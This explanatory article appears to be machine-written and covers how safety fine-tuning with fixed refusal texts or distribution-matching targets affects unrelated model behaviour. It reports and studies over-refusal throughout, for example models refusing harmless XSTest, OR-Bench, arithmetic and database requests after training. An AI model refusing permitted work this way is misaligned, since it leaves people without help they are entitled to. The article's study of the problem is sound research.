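# Do rigid refusal targets disturb unrelated model behaviour more than distillation-style targets?

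## What do "rigid" and "distillation-style" refusal targets mean?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers then train them further, partly to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with a burglary. This further training changes the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that it uses for every task. The training can therefore also make the model refuse harmless requests, solve fewer mathematics problems, or answer unrelated questions differently.

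The amount of such side damage may depend on how developers specify the desired refusal. With a *rigid target*, the model learns to reproduce one fixed response text. With a *distillation-style target*, it learns to match a teacher model's full probability distribution over possible next words. The teacher is often a frozen copy of the model itself. Rigid targets might disturb unrelated behaviour more because they require exact wording where many wordings would do, but it is hard to establish whether this happens.

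*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of basic training on rigid targets. It had GPT-3.5-turbo write safe replies, mostly refusals, to 2,000 hostile prompts, then mixed 100 to 2,000 of these prompt-reply pairs into 20,000 ordinary instructions. Scores on standard benchmarks stayed flat, but the model trained on all 2,000 pairs gave overcautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless test prompts.

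### Fixed texts and full distributions

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, which depends on the prompt and on the answer so far (the *prefix*). The following example uses invented numbers for a harmful prompt and assumes that only three opening tokens matter.

| Opening token | Teacher's probability, q | Model's probability before training, p |
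|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| "I" (as in "I can't help with that") | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| "Sure" | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Training on a fixed text is called *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). If the stored refusal opens with "Sorry" and the model gives that token probability 0.2, the loss at this step is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. This negative logarithm is the *cross-entropy*, and training sums it over all tokens of the stored text. The first token's loss falls to zero only when "Sorry" has probability 1. The target is "one-hot", meaning it puts all the probability on a single token, so it gives "I" zero probability even though "I" opens an equally good refusal.

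Matching a distribution replaces the single stored token with a weighted sum over the vocabulary. As Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, write it out, the loss splits into two parts:

−Σ q(a) ln p(a) = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

H(q) is the teacher's entropy, which measures how spread out its probabilities are. Training the model cannot change H(q), but it can reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. In the example, the loss of 1.50 is the sum of an entropy of 0.94 and a divergence of 0.56. The loss is lowest when the model matches the teacher's probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The 0.1 is the probability of "Sure", so a distillation-style target preserves any unsafe behaviour the teacher has.

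KL divergence depends on the order of its two arguments. With the teacher first (forward KL), it is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.6) = 0.56. With the model first (reverse KL), it is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.1) = 0.75. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it mainly penalises the model for giving low probability to openings that are likely under the teacher. Reverse KL weights each token by the model's probability, and the only positive term here comes from the 0.6 on "Sure". Both are zero when the distributions are equal. The choice matters when the model cannot match the teacher exactly, because minimising forward KL and minimising reverse KL then generally produce different distributions.

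A one-hot target has zero entropy, so its cross-entropy of 1.61 equals its forward KL divergence from the model's starting distribution. The same divergence for the teacher's distribution is 0.56. These figures cover one token on one harmful prompt, so they don't show how the model's answer to an unrelated question, such as one about gardening, will change.

The difference is also one of degree. If a developer drew a new opening from the teacher at every training step, the one-hot losses would average 0.5 × 1.61 + 0.4 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 0.51 = 1.50, the same as the loss for the full distribution. A stored text is rigid because training reuses the same draw; Bianchi and colleagues went through their data up to four times. By the same reasoning, a thousand varied refusals from one teacher are less rigid than one stock sentence attached to a thousand prompts, even though both are fixed texts.

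### The trouble with the word "distillation"

Many methods called "distillation" use rigid targets. This usage goes back at least to Kim and Rush's *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016), a machine translation paper. Their method trains a teacher, uses it to translate the training set, and trains the student on those translations with cross-entropy. The student receives only the teacher's text, not its probabilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that when a developer can see only a teacher's text, as with most commercial models, the soft target becomes a one-hot vector and distillation becomes ordinary SFT.

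The terms "response-based distillation" and "self-distillation" do not make clear whether a model is trained on stored texts or to match a teacher's word distributions. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, use the first term for SFT on about 28,000 answers that OpenAI's o1-mini gave to unsafe prompts in ten languages. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation for machine translation, uses it for both matching word distributions and training on a teacher's sentences. In Yang, Pang and colleagues' *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024), the model rewrites the training answers in its own words and is then trained on those stored texts, again with SFT.

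This affects how results should be interpreted. After training on o1-mini's answers, all three of Zhang and colleagues' student models scored 4.6 to 7.8 percentage points lower on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Judging by the loss function, this drop is evidence about rigid targets written by another model, although the paper's title would suggest counting it against distillation.

### Four choices, not one

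Methods that use fixed texts as targets tend to differ in other ways from methods that use distributions, and any of those differences could produce the side effects.

One difference is who writes the targets. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built their DirectRefusal dataset by taking refusals from an existing collection and putting short, fixed passages of reasoning in front of them, so the model they trained wrote none of the text. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) instructed the model to refuse and had it write its own refusals, discarded those that a safety classifier rejected, and ran SFT on the rest. These targets are still rigid, even though the model wrote them.

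Another difference is whose text the model follows during training. With a stored refusal, the model learns what comes after "Sorry, I" but gets no practice at what to do after "Sure, here is". *On-policy* training lets the model write its own answer and corrects it at whatever prefix it has reached. Song and Zheng stress that this is separate from the form of the target, since one can match full distributions on either stored texts or fresh samples. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes OPSA, in which the model samples its own answers and a frozen copy, given an extra safety instruction, supplies a full distribution at every token. OPCT, from *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), is also on-policy.

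Finally, developers can try to preserve the rest of the model's behaviour or leave it unconstrained. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) trains on stored refusals for political manipulation and adds a *KL anchor*, a second loss that penalises divergence from a frozen copy of the original model, the *reference model*, on benign prompts. *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training* (Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi, 2024) builds the anchor into the target, which is the original distribution with unwanted tokens given zero probability and the rest rescaled.

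| Method | Form of target | Who wrote it | Text followed in training | Other behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal, Huang and colleagues | Stored text | An outside source | Stored | Left free |
| o1-mini answers, Zhang and colleagues | Stored text | Another model | Stored | Left free |
| ThinkSafe, Lee and colleagues | Stored text | The model, told to refuse | Stored | The model's own benign answers added to the data |
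| Stored refusals with a KL anchor, López-Ávila and colleagues | Stored text for refusals | The model, told to refuse | Stored | KL anchor on benign prompts |
| Targeted negative training, Zhang and colleagues | Distribution | The original model, minus unwanted tokens | The original model's stored outputs | All other tokens matched to the original |
| OPSA, Fu and colleagues | Distribution | A frozen copy with a safety instruction | Fresh samples | Benign prompts matched to the copy with a helpfulness instruction |

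DirectRefusal and OPSA differ in every column, so a better result for OPSA would not show that distribution targets disturb unrelated behaviour less than text targets. ThinkSafe and OPSA are more alike, since both take their targets from the model itself, but they still differ in the form of the target, the text that the model follows, and the treatment of benign prompts. The method of López-Ávila and colleagues fits neither label, because it uses rigid targets where the model should refuse and a distribution everywhere else.

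The table leaves out one more variable, the share of the network that training can change. Huang and colleagues updated every weight, while Lee and colleagues froze the original weights and trained small added matrices, a technique called LoRA that itself limits side effects. Scores from different papers are therefore a poor basis for ranking targets.

### Measuring the side effects

*Over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests, has the most direct tests. The usual one is *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which contains 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. The safe questions test whether a model reacts to a word like "kill" and ignores its context. Each is a single English sentence with no preceding conversation. Röttger and colleagues warn that passing the test proves little, although failing it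 does reveal a weakness.

The measured refusal rate depends to a surprising degree on the scoring method. Hand scoring of answers from Meta's Llama 2 chat model, with its original system prompt, found 38% full refusals and another 21.6% partial ones, in which the model both refuses and helps. The total was 48.4% when scored by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot", and 36% with GPT-4 as a judge. All three methods ranked the tested models in the same order, so comparisons within one paper are safer than absolute rates. The automatic methods recorded few partial refusals. Later studies generally score automatically, so they could miss the effect of a training method that turns clear answers into partial refusals.

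*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, a dataset whose benign test set has 250 prompts that look like jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model out of its safety rules) but contain no harmful intent. In one experiment, a Llama 2 model trained on general instructions and only the harmful examples from the dataset's training part refused 54.4% of these prompts and 10.0% of XSTest's safe questions. When the training data also included benign examples, the rates were 1.6% and 8.8%. Testing with XSTest alone would therefore have missed nearly all of the over-refusal. Fu and colleagues describe the WildJailbreak prompts as naturally distributed, although language models wrote them by wrapping harmless requests in jailbreak tactics. Neither test reveals much about how a model handles plain requests for a recipe or a cover letter, which are the most literally unrelated to a refusal.

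To measure *capability*, researchers run ordinary benchmarks before and after safety training. MATH-500 contains 500 competition mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. For HumanEval and MBPP, the model writes short programs, which a script runs against tests. IFEval uses a program to check whether an answer follows formal instructions such as a word limit. Huang and colleagues called the loss of reasoning ability from safety training the *safety tax*.

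These scores are objective but narrow, and a drop has more than one possible cause. A model that has learned to cut its reasoning short may fail a problem that it could still solve if it worked through the steps. Slight damage would probably show first on problems near the edge of a model's ability, and a high starting score leaves few of these. Qwen3-8B, one of the models in Fu and colleagues' experiments, starts at 97.0% on MATH-500. A benchmark score can also rise while much else gets worse. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model on GSM8K in the ordinary way, its GSM8K score rose from 29.4% to 31.9%. But on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 varied instructions, the share of its answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of an older reference model fell from 66% to 23%.

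Researchers use tests such as AlpacaEval to look for *broad shifts*, which are changes in tone, values or general helpfulness on subjects that the training didn't cover. The most alarming kind is *emergent misalignment*, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task. Researchers usually ask the model open-ended questions and have a second model, the judge, score the answers, so the results depend on how accurate the judge is. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human ones on a sample of 300 prompts and found a discrepancy of 4.6%. This is reassuring, but labelling an answer safe or unsafe is easier than noticing a change in the model's character. Bianchi and colleagues trained a scorer only on answers to hostile questions, and it rated helpful replies to everyday instructions as harmful.

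These tests also miss any shift on a subject that their questions don't cover. One could instead measure the KL divergence from the reference model on ordinary prompts, which needs no judge and detects every kind of change, including harmless rewording. Lee and colleagues caution, however, that the divergence of a training target does not by itself determine how well the trained model performs.

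## Why does a refusal learned on one prompt change answers to others?

A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a training step that makes "Sorry" more likely after a request for help with a burglary will also change, at least slightly, how the model answers a question about gardening. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) gives a formula for how much training on one prompt changes the answer to another. Ren and Sutherland did not set out to explain refusals, but their formula is useful here because it separates the effect of the target from the effect of the prompts.

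### One training step, two prompts

Before a model produces probabilities, it gives every token a score, called a *logit*. The softmax function then exponentiates these scores and rescales them to sum to one. Suppose that training takes one small step on prompt x. At the first token of the answer to another prompt, x′, the log-probabilities change by approximately

Δ log p(x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x)

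where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

G is the error signal, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits on the training prompt. For cross-entropy it is p − q, the model's probabilities minus the target's. Because of the minus sign in the formula, training lowers the logits of tokens with a positive signal and raises those of tokens with a negative one. Within a single step, the target affects only G.

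K is the kernel, which measures how similar the two prompts are for the model. It is the product of two sets of gradients, one for x and one for x′, each containing the gradient of every logit with respect to every trainable weight. The product is large if the answers to both prompts depend on the same weights in the same way, and near zero if they depend on different ones. The kernel has an entry for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, so researchers usually report a single number, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This measures how strongly one prompt influences another, but not in which direction.

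A keeps the probabilities on x′ summing to one by subtracting the average logit change, weighted by the model's current probabilities on x′. A change that raises every logit equally therefore has no effect.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025), a doctoral thesis that extends the earlier paper, illustrates the formula with a network that recognises handwritten digits. After one deliberately large training step on an image of a 4, the network gave the label "4" more probability for an image of a 9, which looks similar, but its answer for a 0 hardly changed.

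For SFT on a whole refusal, the formula sums one term per stored token. It is an approximation that works for small steps and plain gradient descent, and it omits the momentum that most practical optimisers use. The kernel also changes during training. In the digit experiment its size changed a good deal, but the ranking of which digits influenced which stayed fairly stable.

Ren also tested the account on language models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, training them on 5,000 prompts with preferred answers and tracking 500 of those prompts. Rewordings of the correct answer became more likely at first and then less likely, but the probability of the training answer to a *different* question kept rising. Ren attributes this rise both to that answer's resemblance to the correct one and to training on the question it belongs to. Ren and Sutherland suggest this may be why fine-tuned models use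 phrases from one answer in another. A stock refusal should be an extreme case because it is the training answer to hundreds of prompts, but this experiment did not include one.

### The error signal from a fixed refusal

The following example, again with invented numbers, compares the signals from two targets at the first token of the answer to a harmful prompt. The rigid target is "Sorry". The distillation-style target gives "I" a probability of 0.75 and "Sorry" 0.25.

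| Opening token | Model's probability, p | Signal from the rigid target | Signal from the distillation-style target |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| "Here" | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| "I" | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.60 |
| "Sorry" | 0.05 | −0.95 | −0.20 |

Both targets push the unsafe openings "Sure" and "Here" down by the same amount. They differ only in how they affect the refusal openings, since the rigid target also pushes "I" down while the distillation-style target pushes it up. The full signal vector has length 1.15 for the rigid target and 0.89 for the distillation-style target, so the gap is modest at the start of training.

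The gap is much wider later in training. Suppose the model has reached probabilities of 0, 0, 0.75 and 0.25, and so always refuses. The distillation-style signal is zero in every entry, so training on this prompt no longer changes the weights. The rigid signal is 0, 0, 0.75 and −0.75, with a length of 1.06, which is nearly as large as at the start. Training with the rigid target will continue to lower the probability of "I" until "Sorry" has all the probability.

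A gardening question can illustrate the effect on another prompt. In this example, the model opens its answer with "Sure" 70% of the time, "Here" 25%, "I" 4% and "Sorry" 1%. We assume that one step changes each logit on the harmful prompt by the negative of the signal, and each logit on the gardening question by half as much. A real kernel mixes tokens in more complicated ways, but this simplification is enough to show the pattern.

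After the first step, the combined probability of "I" and "Sorry" rises from 5% to 6.7% under the rigid target and to 8.0% under the distillation-style target. If both tokens lead to refusals on this question too, the distillation-style target has spread refusal more than the rigid one. This is because it pushes up "I", which was already the likelier of the two tokens here, and the same push adds more probability to a likelier token.

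In the later phase, the model already always refuses the harmful prompt, but training with the rigid target continues until "Sorry" reaches 99% on that prompt. If we start again from the original gardening probabilities, this phase alone raises "Sorry" from 1% to 4.1% and cuts "I" from 4% to 1.0%. Many ordinary answers begin with "I", as in "I'd prune them in March", so the extra training makes a normal opening rarer on a question unrelated to safety. The distillation-style target causes no further change in this phase.

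On this arithmetic, the case against rigid targets is about persistence. A fixed text need not spread more refusal per step, but it keeps producing a signal after the model has learned to refuse. Stopping early would remove much of the difference. (How far each target takes the model from its original distribution is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

The simple form p − q belongs to cross-entropy and forward KL. Many on-policy methods minimise reverse KL instead, and *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) derives the corresponding signal for a token v:

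p(v) × [ln(p(v)/q(v)) − KL(p‖q)]

Because of the leading p(v), a token the model almost never produces gets only a weak push up or down. This signal also vanishes when the two distributions match. But reverse KL requires the teacher to give some probability to everything the model might write. In the example above, the target gives "Sure" zero probability, so the reverse KL is infinite.

### When sampled texts and distributions are equivalent

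However, the error signals from freshly drawn openings average out to the signal from the full distribution, just as the losses do. In the example, three draws in four are "I", which gives a signal of 0.60, 0.20, −0.85 and 0.05. The rest are "Sorry", which gives 0.60, 0.20, 0.15 and −0.95. Weighted by how often each occurs, the average is 0.60, 0.20, −0.60 and −0.20, exactly the signal from the full distribution.

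In general, SFT on a teacher's own samples is a noisy form of distillation from that teacher. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025) proves that replacing the teacher's distribution with a sample leaves the expected gradient unchanged if the sampling is unbiased. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) derives the ordinary SFT loss from forward-KL distillation by replacing the teacher's distribution with tokens sampled from it.

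The equivalence applies only when the model trains on text the teacher wrote. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) treats SFT on stored teacher answers as an approximation to forward KL on teacher-written prefixes. On-policy distillation usually combines student-written prefixes with reverse KL. If it causes less damage than SFT, its use of the teacher's full distribution may not be the reason.

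Once the model in the example has matched the target, the remaining training signal is noise. A drawn "I" still gives a signal of length 0.35 and a drawn "Sorry" one of length 1.06, but these signals cancel on average, whereas those from an unchanging "Sorry" all point the same way. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) compares training on a teacher's soft labels with training on single labels drawn from them, and identifies lower variance as the advantage of soft labels. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) traces a similar argument to Menon and colleagues, who in 2021 explained the benefit of soft labels by their lower variance compared with hard class labels.

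Any systematic difference between training on fixed texts and training on full distributions must therefore come from having too few samples, repeating them, or taking them from a source other than the intended teacher. A dataset with one stored refusal per prompt has too few samples, and training on it for several passes repeats them. Refusals written by another model pull the trained model towards the writer's habits, but training on the writer's full distribution would do the same, so this harm isn't strictly due to the form of the target.

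Having only one refusal per prompt may matter less than it seems, because training on one prompt also changes the answers to similar prompts. If half of the training prompts have a refusal opening with "I" and half have one opening with "Sorry", the model will at first learn roughly an even mixture of the two for every prompt. Ren observed this kind of averaging in small classifiers. When an example's label was wrong or ambiguous, the network's prediction first moved towards the true distribution because of training on similar examples. Once the network had learned those examples and their error signals had shrunk, the prediction turned towards the example's own fixed label.

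If refusals behave the same way, training on a varied set of fixed texts would work much like training on a distribution for about the first pass through the data, then become rigid as the model memorises individual answers. A single stock sentence would be rigid from the start, because neighbouring prompts all have the same target. A later section covers whether some refusal wordings do more damage than others.

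Ren also ran a comparison in which only the targets differed. An image classifier trained on fixed labels from CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, reached 78.07% accuracy. The same architecture reached 78.40% when trained on a fully trained teacher's distributions, and 80.09% when trained on distributions averaged over the teacher's training. Both kinds of soft target improved accuracy, but most of the gain came from the averaging. The test used new pictures from the same 100 classes, so it measured how well the network learned its task, not whether training disturbed its other behaviour.

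### Which harmless prompts pick up the refusal

Experiments on over-refusal give some evidence about the kernel. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated Bianchi and colleagues' recipe on two Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3 8B. They combined 20,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset with 1,000 harmful prompts, each paired with a refusal written by GPT-4o, and trained for three or four passes over the data. The two larger models then gave safe responses to over 90% of harmful test prompts, and the smallest to about 75%. All three also refused more than 20% of the safe XSTest questions, and between 28% and 66% of the prompts in OR-Bench, a larger set of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

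Lu and colleagues also looked for a tendency to refuse that had not yet shown up in the answers, by adding up the probabilities that the model gave to a list of refusal phrases. For the prompt "Describe what happens when a hurricane forms", this total reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of training on the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, but fluctuated only slightly on the two larger models. The total also rose sharply when they tested the small model on 300 general Alpaca prompts. So the tendency to refuse can spread to ordinary requests, at least in a model of this size, even when ordinary examples outnumber refusals by twenty to one.

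To find out why, they estimated the kernel for 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless ones that sound harmful, and 25 ordinary ones. The full calculation is impractical for a model with billions of weights, so they used only the most likely first tokens and the gradients of some layers. The average similarity between the harmful and harmful-sounding prompts was high and stayed roughly constant throughout training. Under the formula, refusals can keep spreading from one group to the other only if this similarity persists.

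Harmful-sounding prompts were more similar to ordinary prompts than ordinary prompts were to each other, which doesn't fit so neatly. Lu and colleagues suggest a flaw left over from pre-training but don't explain it. The summary number also ignores direction, so a high value shows that two prompts affect each other, but not that refusal spreads from one to the other.

Their second experiment is stronger evidence, because it changed the similarity and kept the refusals the same. Before the safety training, they added a short stage of *contrastive refinement*, which trains the model to represent harmful and harmful-sounding prompts more differently in one of its middle layers. It used 500 harmful prompts and the 250 safe questions from XSTest. The measured similarity between the two groups fell substantially. After the usual training on the same 1,000 refusals, refusals on OR-Bench were much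 lower:

| Model | Refused on OR-Bench, standard training | With the 250 safe questions added to the SFT data | With contrastive refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28% | 31% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% | 47% | 29% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41% | 41% | 15% |

The middle column makes it unlikely that the model benefited only from being given 250 more harmless questions. Safety barely changed on the larger models and improved on the smallest, but Llama 3 8B's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, fell from 45% to 39%. The experiment shows that the same rigid targets can cause very different amounts of over-refusal, depending on how the model represents the prompts. Lu and colleagues trained only on fixed refusals, so it can't show whether training on distributions would have done better.

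Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, approached the same problem through the training data. A harmful request usually contains a good deal of harmless language. One training prompt asks how to get into a locked office cabinet and take confidential papers. Its mentions of cabinets, papers and offices are harmless, and it opens like thousands of ordinary questions. Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training prompt, and they call what remains a *refusal trigger*. For this prompt, the trigger is a question about retrieving office documents legally.

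They then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 8B that rarely refuses anything, using a loss that gave refusals 20% of the weight and benign examples 80%. The model refused 71% of the triggers. The refusal rate fell as GPT-4o's rewordings became less like the originals, reaching 45% for the loosest versions. A similarity kernel would predict this gradual decline. But when the training used refusals alone, the model refused 100% of the triggers and 96% of the loosest versions, so over this range the wording hardly mattered unless something else in the training counteracted the refusals.

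That suggests using the triggers themselves as benign training examples, with helpful answers. In the formula, a helpful answer to a nearly identical prompt produces an error signal that pushes "Sure" up and "Sorry" down, and the high similarity spreads this effect to the same prompts that refusal would otherwise reach. A helpful answer to a dissimilar prompt cancels much less of the refusal's effect. Xue and colleagues compared 248 such matched examples with about 22,000 general ones from Alpaca. The table shows the percentage of harmless requests refused, except in the last row, which shows the percentage of harmful requests answered. The final column shows results from reinforcement learning, a different training method.

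| Test | Before training | SFT, 22,000 general examples | SFT, 248 matched examples | Reinforcement learning, general examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koala (everyday requests) | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 | 6.7 |
| JailbreakBench, benign requests | 10 | 96 | 56 | 67 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0 | 95.8 | 1.0 | 0 |
| SQL-1K (database queries) | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| OR-Bench, hard prompts | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 | 98.5 |
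| SORRY-Bench, harmful requests answered | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 | 8.2 |

With SFT, training on the matched examples gave far better results on all five harmless tests but made the model slightly less safe. Xue and colleagues write that refusals fell below the untrained model's level, but in their figures for this model, refusals are above that level on all five tests.

The two datasets differ in size as well as content, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of similarity. A further test, which replaced the matched examples with looser rewordings, comes closer. Refusals on Koala rose from 21% to 55%, and to 60% with the loosest rewordings, about the same as the 57% with 22,000 general examples. Closeness to the refused prompts therefore seems to matter much more than the number of examples for preventing this kind of spillover.

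The arithmetic results are harder to explain. A GSM8K problem about apples or bus fares has little in common with a request for help with a crime, yet after SFT with general examples the model refused nearly all the GSM8K problems. Xue and colleagues found that the Koala requests a model refused had internal representations closer to those of the triggers than the requests it answered did, but they studied a Llama 2 model trained only on refusals and did not estimate gradient kernels. Perhaps the arithmetic problems and the harmful prompts are alike only in being requests, and the model had learned to open its reply to most requests with a refusal. This would be the kind of spillover that matters most for unrelated behaviour, and everyday similarity between prompts would not predict it.

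Only the last column hints at whether the form of the target matters. There, Xue and colleagues had the model write its own answers instead of training it on stored refusals. A rule-based check rewarded safe answers, and a KL penalty kept the model close to its original distribution. With the same general benign data as in the second column, refusals fell from 96% to 0% on arithmetic problems and from 99% to 2% on database queries. But the model still refused 98.5% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, so severe over-refusal near the boundary can occur without a fixed refusal text as the target.

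Reinforcement learning removed the rigid target, trained the model on its own text instead of stored text, and penalised it for changing. Any of these could account for the improvement on distant prompts. The model also answered 8.2% of harmful requests, compared with 1.4% after the corresponding SFT run, which suggests that the safety training was somewhat weaker. A fair test would train the same model on the same prompts, once with a fixed refusal and once with a distribution over refusals, and stop both runs at the same level of safety.

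## What is the smallest change that removes an unwanted answer?

The distribution-style target in the last worked example gave "I" a probability of 0.75 and "Sorry" 0.25. These are the model's starting probabilities for "I" and "Sorry", scaled up to sum to one after removing "Sure" and "Here". In their 2024 paper on targeted negative training, Zhang and colleagues call this a *minimal targeted update*. Among all distributions that never produce an unwanted output, it is the closest to the original in KL divergence.

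### Why removing and rescaling gives the closest distribution

Let p be the original distribution, and let α be the total probability it gives to acceptable outputs. The rescaled distribution p⁺ gives each acceptable output y the probability p(y)/α, and every unwanted output zero. Now take any other distribution r that also gives unwanted outputs zero. On acceptable outputs p equals α p⁺, so

KL(r‖p) = Σ r(y) ln [r(y) / (α p⁺(y))] = −ln α + KL(r‖p⁺)

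The first term is the same for every r. The second is never negative and is zero only when r equals p⁺. So p⁺ is the single closest choice, at a distance of −ln α. This short proof comes from Lee and colleagues, who apply it to whole refusals. Zhang and colleagues get the same result from a general theorem about projecting one distribution onto a set of others.

By Bayes' rule, p⁺ is also the original distribution conditioned on the output being acceptable. The ratio between the probabilities of any two acceptable outputs therefore does not change. For example, "I" was three times as likely as "Sorry" before the update and still is afterwards.

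If the original distribution were the first argument, the divergence would be infinite for every r that gives zero probability to something the original sometimes produced, so it could not be used to rank the candidates.

For the harmful prompt in the example, the original probabilities were 0.60 for "Sure", 0.20 for "Here", 0.15 for "I" and 0.05 for "Sorry". The changes below are measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

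| New distribution over the first token | Cost | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| "Sure" and "Here" banned, the rest rescaled | −ln 0.20 = 1.61 | 0 |
| Always "I" | −ln 0.15 = 1.90 | 0.29 |
| Always "Sorry" | −ln 0.05 = 3.00 | 1.39 |

Forcing "Sorry" requires a change of 3.00 nats, nearly twice the 1.61 nats that any refusal target needs to stop the model complying. Fixing an opening that the model is already more likely to use adds only 0.29 nats to that minimum. The excess therefore depends on which text the developer fixes, as well as on fixing text at all.

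The gap can become much larger over a whole answer. Suppose a model refuses a certain prompt 5% of the time, and a stored refusal has 20 tokens, each with probability 0.5 given the ones before it. Conditioning the model on a refusal of any kind changes its distribution by −ln 0.05, or 3.0 nats. Forcing the stored text changes it by 20 × ln 2, or 13.9 nats, so almost 11 nats of that change come from requiring the exact wording.

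Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a softer version of the same target. Zhang and colleagues note that its optimum is the original probability of each output multiplied by exp(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. With a reward of 1 for acceptable openings, 0 for the others and β = 0.2, "Sure" and "Here" would have a combined probability of 2.6%. As β shrinks, the result approaches a complete ban on both.

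### Targeted Negative Training step by step

*Masked distillation* trains a model to match the rescaled distribution. Zhang and colleagues' version, Targeted Negative Training (TNT), works one token at a time:

1. The original model writes an answer to each training input, and the developer keeps a frozen copy of the model.
2. A person or a program marks each token that is unacceptable given the text before it.
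3. The frozen copy computes its full next-token distribution at every position in the answer.
4. At a marked token, the target is that distribution with the marked token set to zero and the rest rescaled. Everywhere else, the target is the copy's distribution, unchanged.
5. Training reduces the divergence between the model and the target, summed over all positions. A weight sets how much the marked positions count.

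The method works on tokens because the exact target is easy to compute at the token level. A written answer is one of an enormous number of possible answers, but computing its probabilities gives the full next-token distribution at every prefix. Using the model's own answers also concentrates training on the prefixes that the model is likely to reach. Zhang and colleagues also included the positions after a marked token. A perfectly updated model would never reach those positions, but in early trials including them helped keep the model close to the original.

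Zhang and colleagues tried both directions of KL. To keep reverse KL finite, they added 0.000001 to every entry of the target and rescaled. *Unilogit* (2025), a later method for making models forget training data, sets the unwanted token's target probability to one divided by the vocabulary size instead of zero.

The order of bans doesn't matter. Banning "Sure" today and "Here" next month gives the same target as banning both at once. Training on examples of good answers generally lacks this property, because an example doesn't specify how probable the good answer should be.

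### What the 2024 experiments found

Zhang and colleagues tested TNT mainly on T5 base, which has 220 million parameters and is tiny by present standards. They used two tasks, neither of which involved refusals. In one, the model summarised news articles from the XSUM dataset, and a program flagged names in the summary that did not appear in the article. About 21% of the original model's summaries contained such a name. In the other, the model replied to online comments from the Civil Comments dataset, and a classifier flagged toxic words in 8.2% of its replies.

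The two baselines lower the probability of flagged tokens without specifying which tokens should gain it. *Negative likelihood* minimises ln p for the flagged token, a loss with no lower limit. *Unlikelihood* maximises ln(1 − p), which cannot exceed zero. Both were combined with ordinary SFT on the remaining tokens of the model's answers, because without it the model soon produced only gibberish.

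The table compares versions that cut toxicity by at least 75%. The last two columns count obvious faults in roughly 22,000 test replies.

| Loss at flagged tokens | Loss at all other tokens | Toxic replies | Replies identical to the original's | Repeated words | Stray "??" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | None | 8.2% | 100% | 16 | 4 |
| Negative likelihood | Stored token | 1.8% | 2.1% | 287 | 136 |
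| Unlikelihood | Stored token | 1.7% | 20.4% | 23 | 1,122 |
| Masked distribution, reverse KL | Stored token | 1.9% | 22.9% | 23 | 1 |
| Masked distribution, reverse KL | Full distribution | 1.0% | 39.6% | 21 | 3 |
| Masked distribution, forward KL | Full distribution | 1.9% | 40.1% | 33 | 3 |

Unlikelihood training damaged the model's fluency. The original model wrote "I'm not a troll", but the new one wrote "I'm not a ?? inbot". The loss had removed "troll" without specifying a replacement. The stray question marks almost disappeared when training used a masked target at the flagged tokens and the same SFT loss elsewhere.

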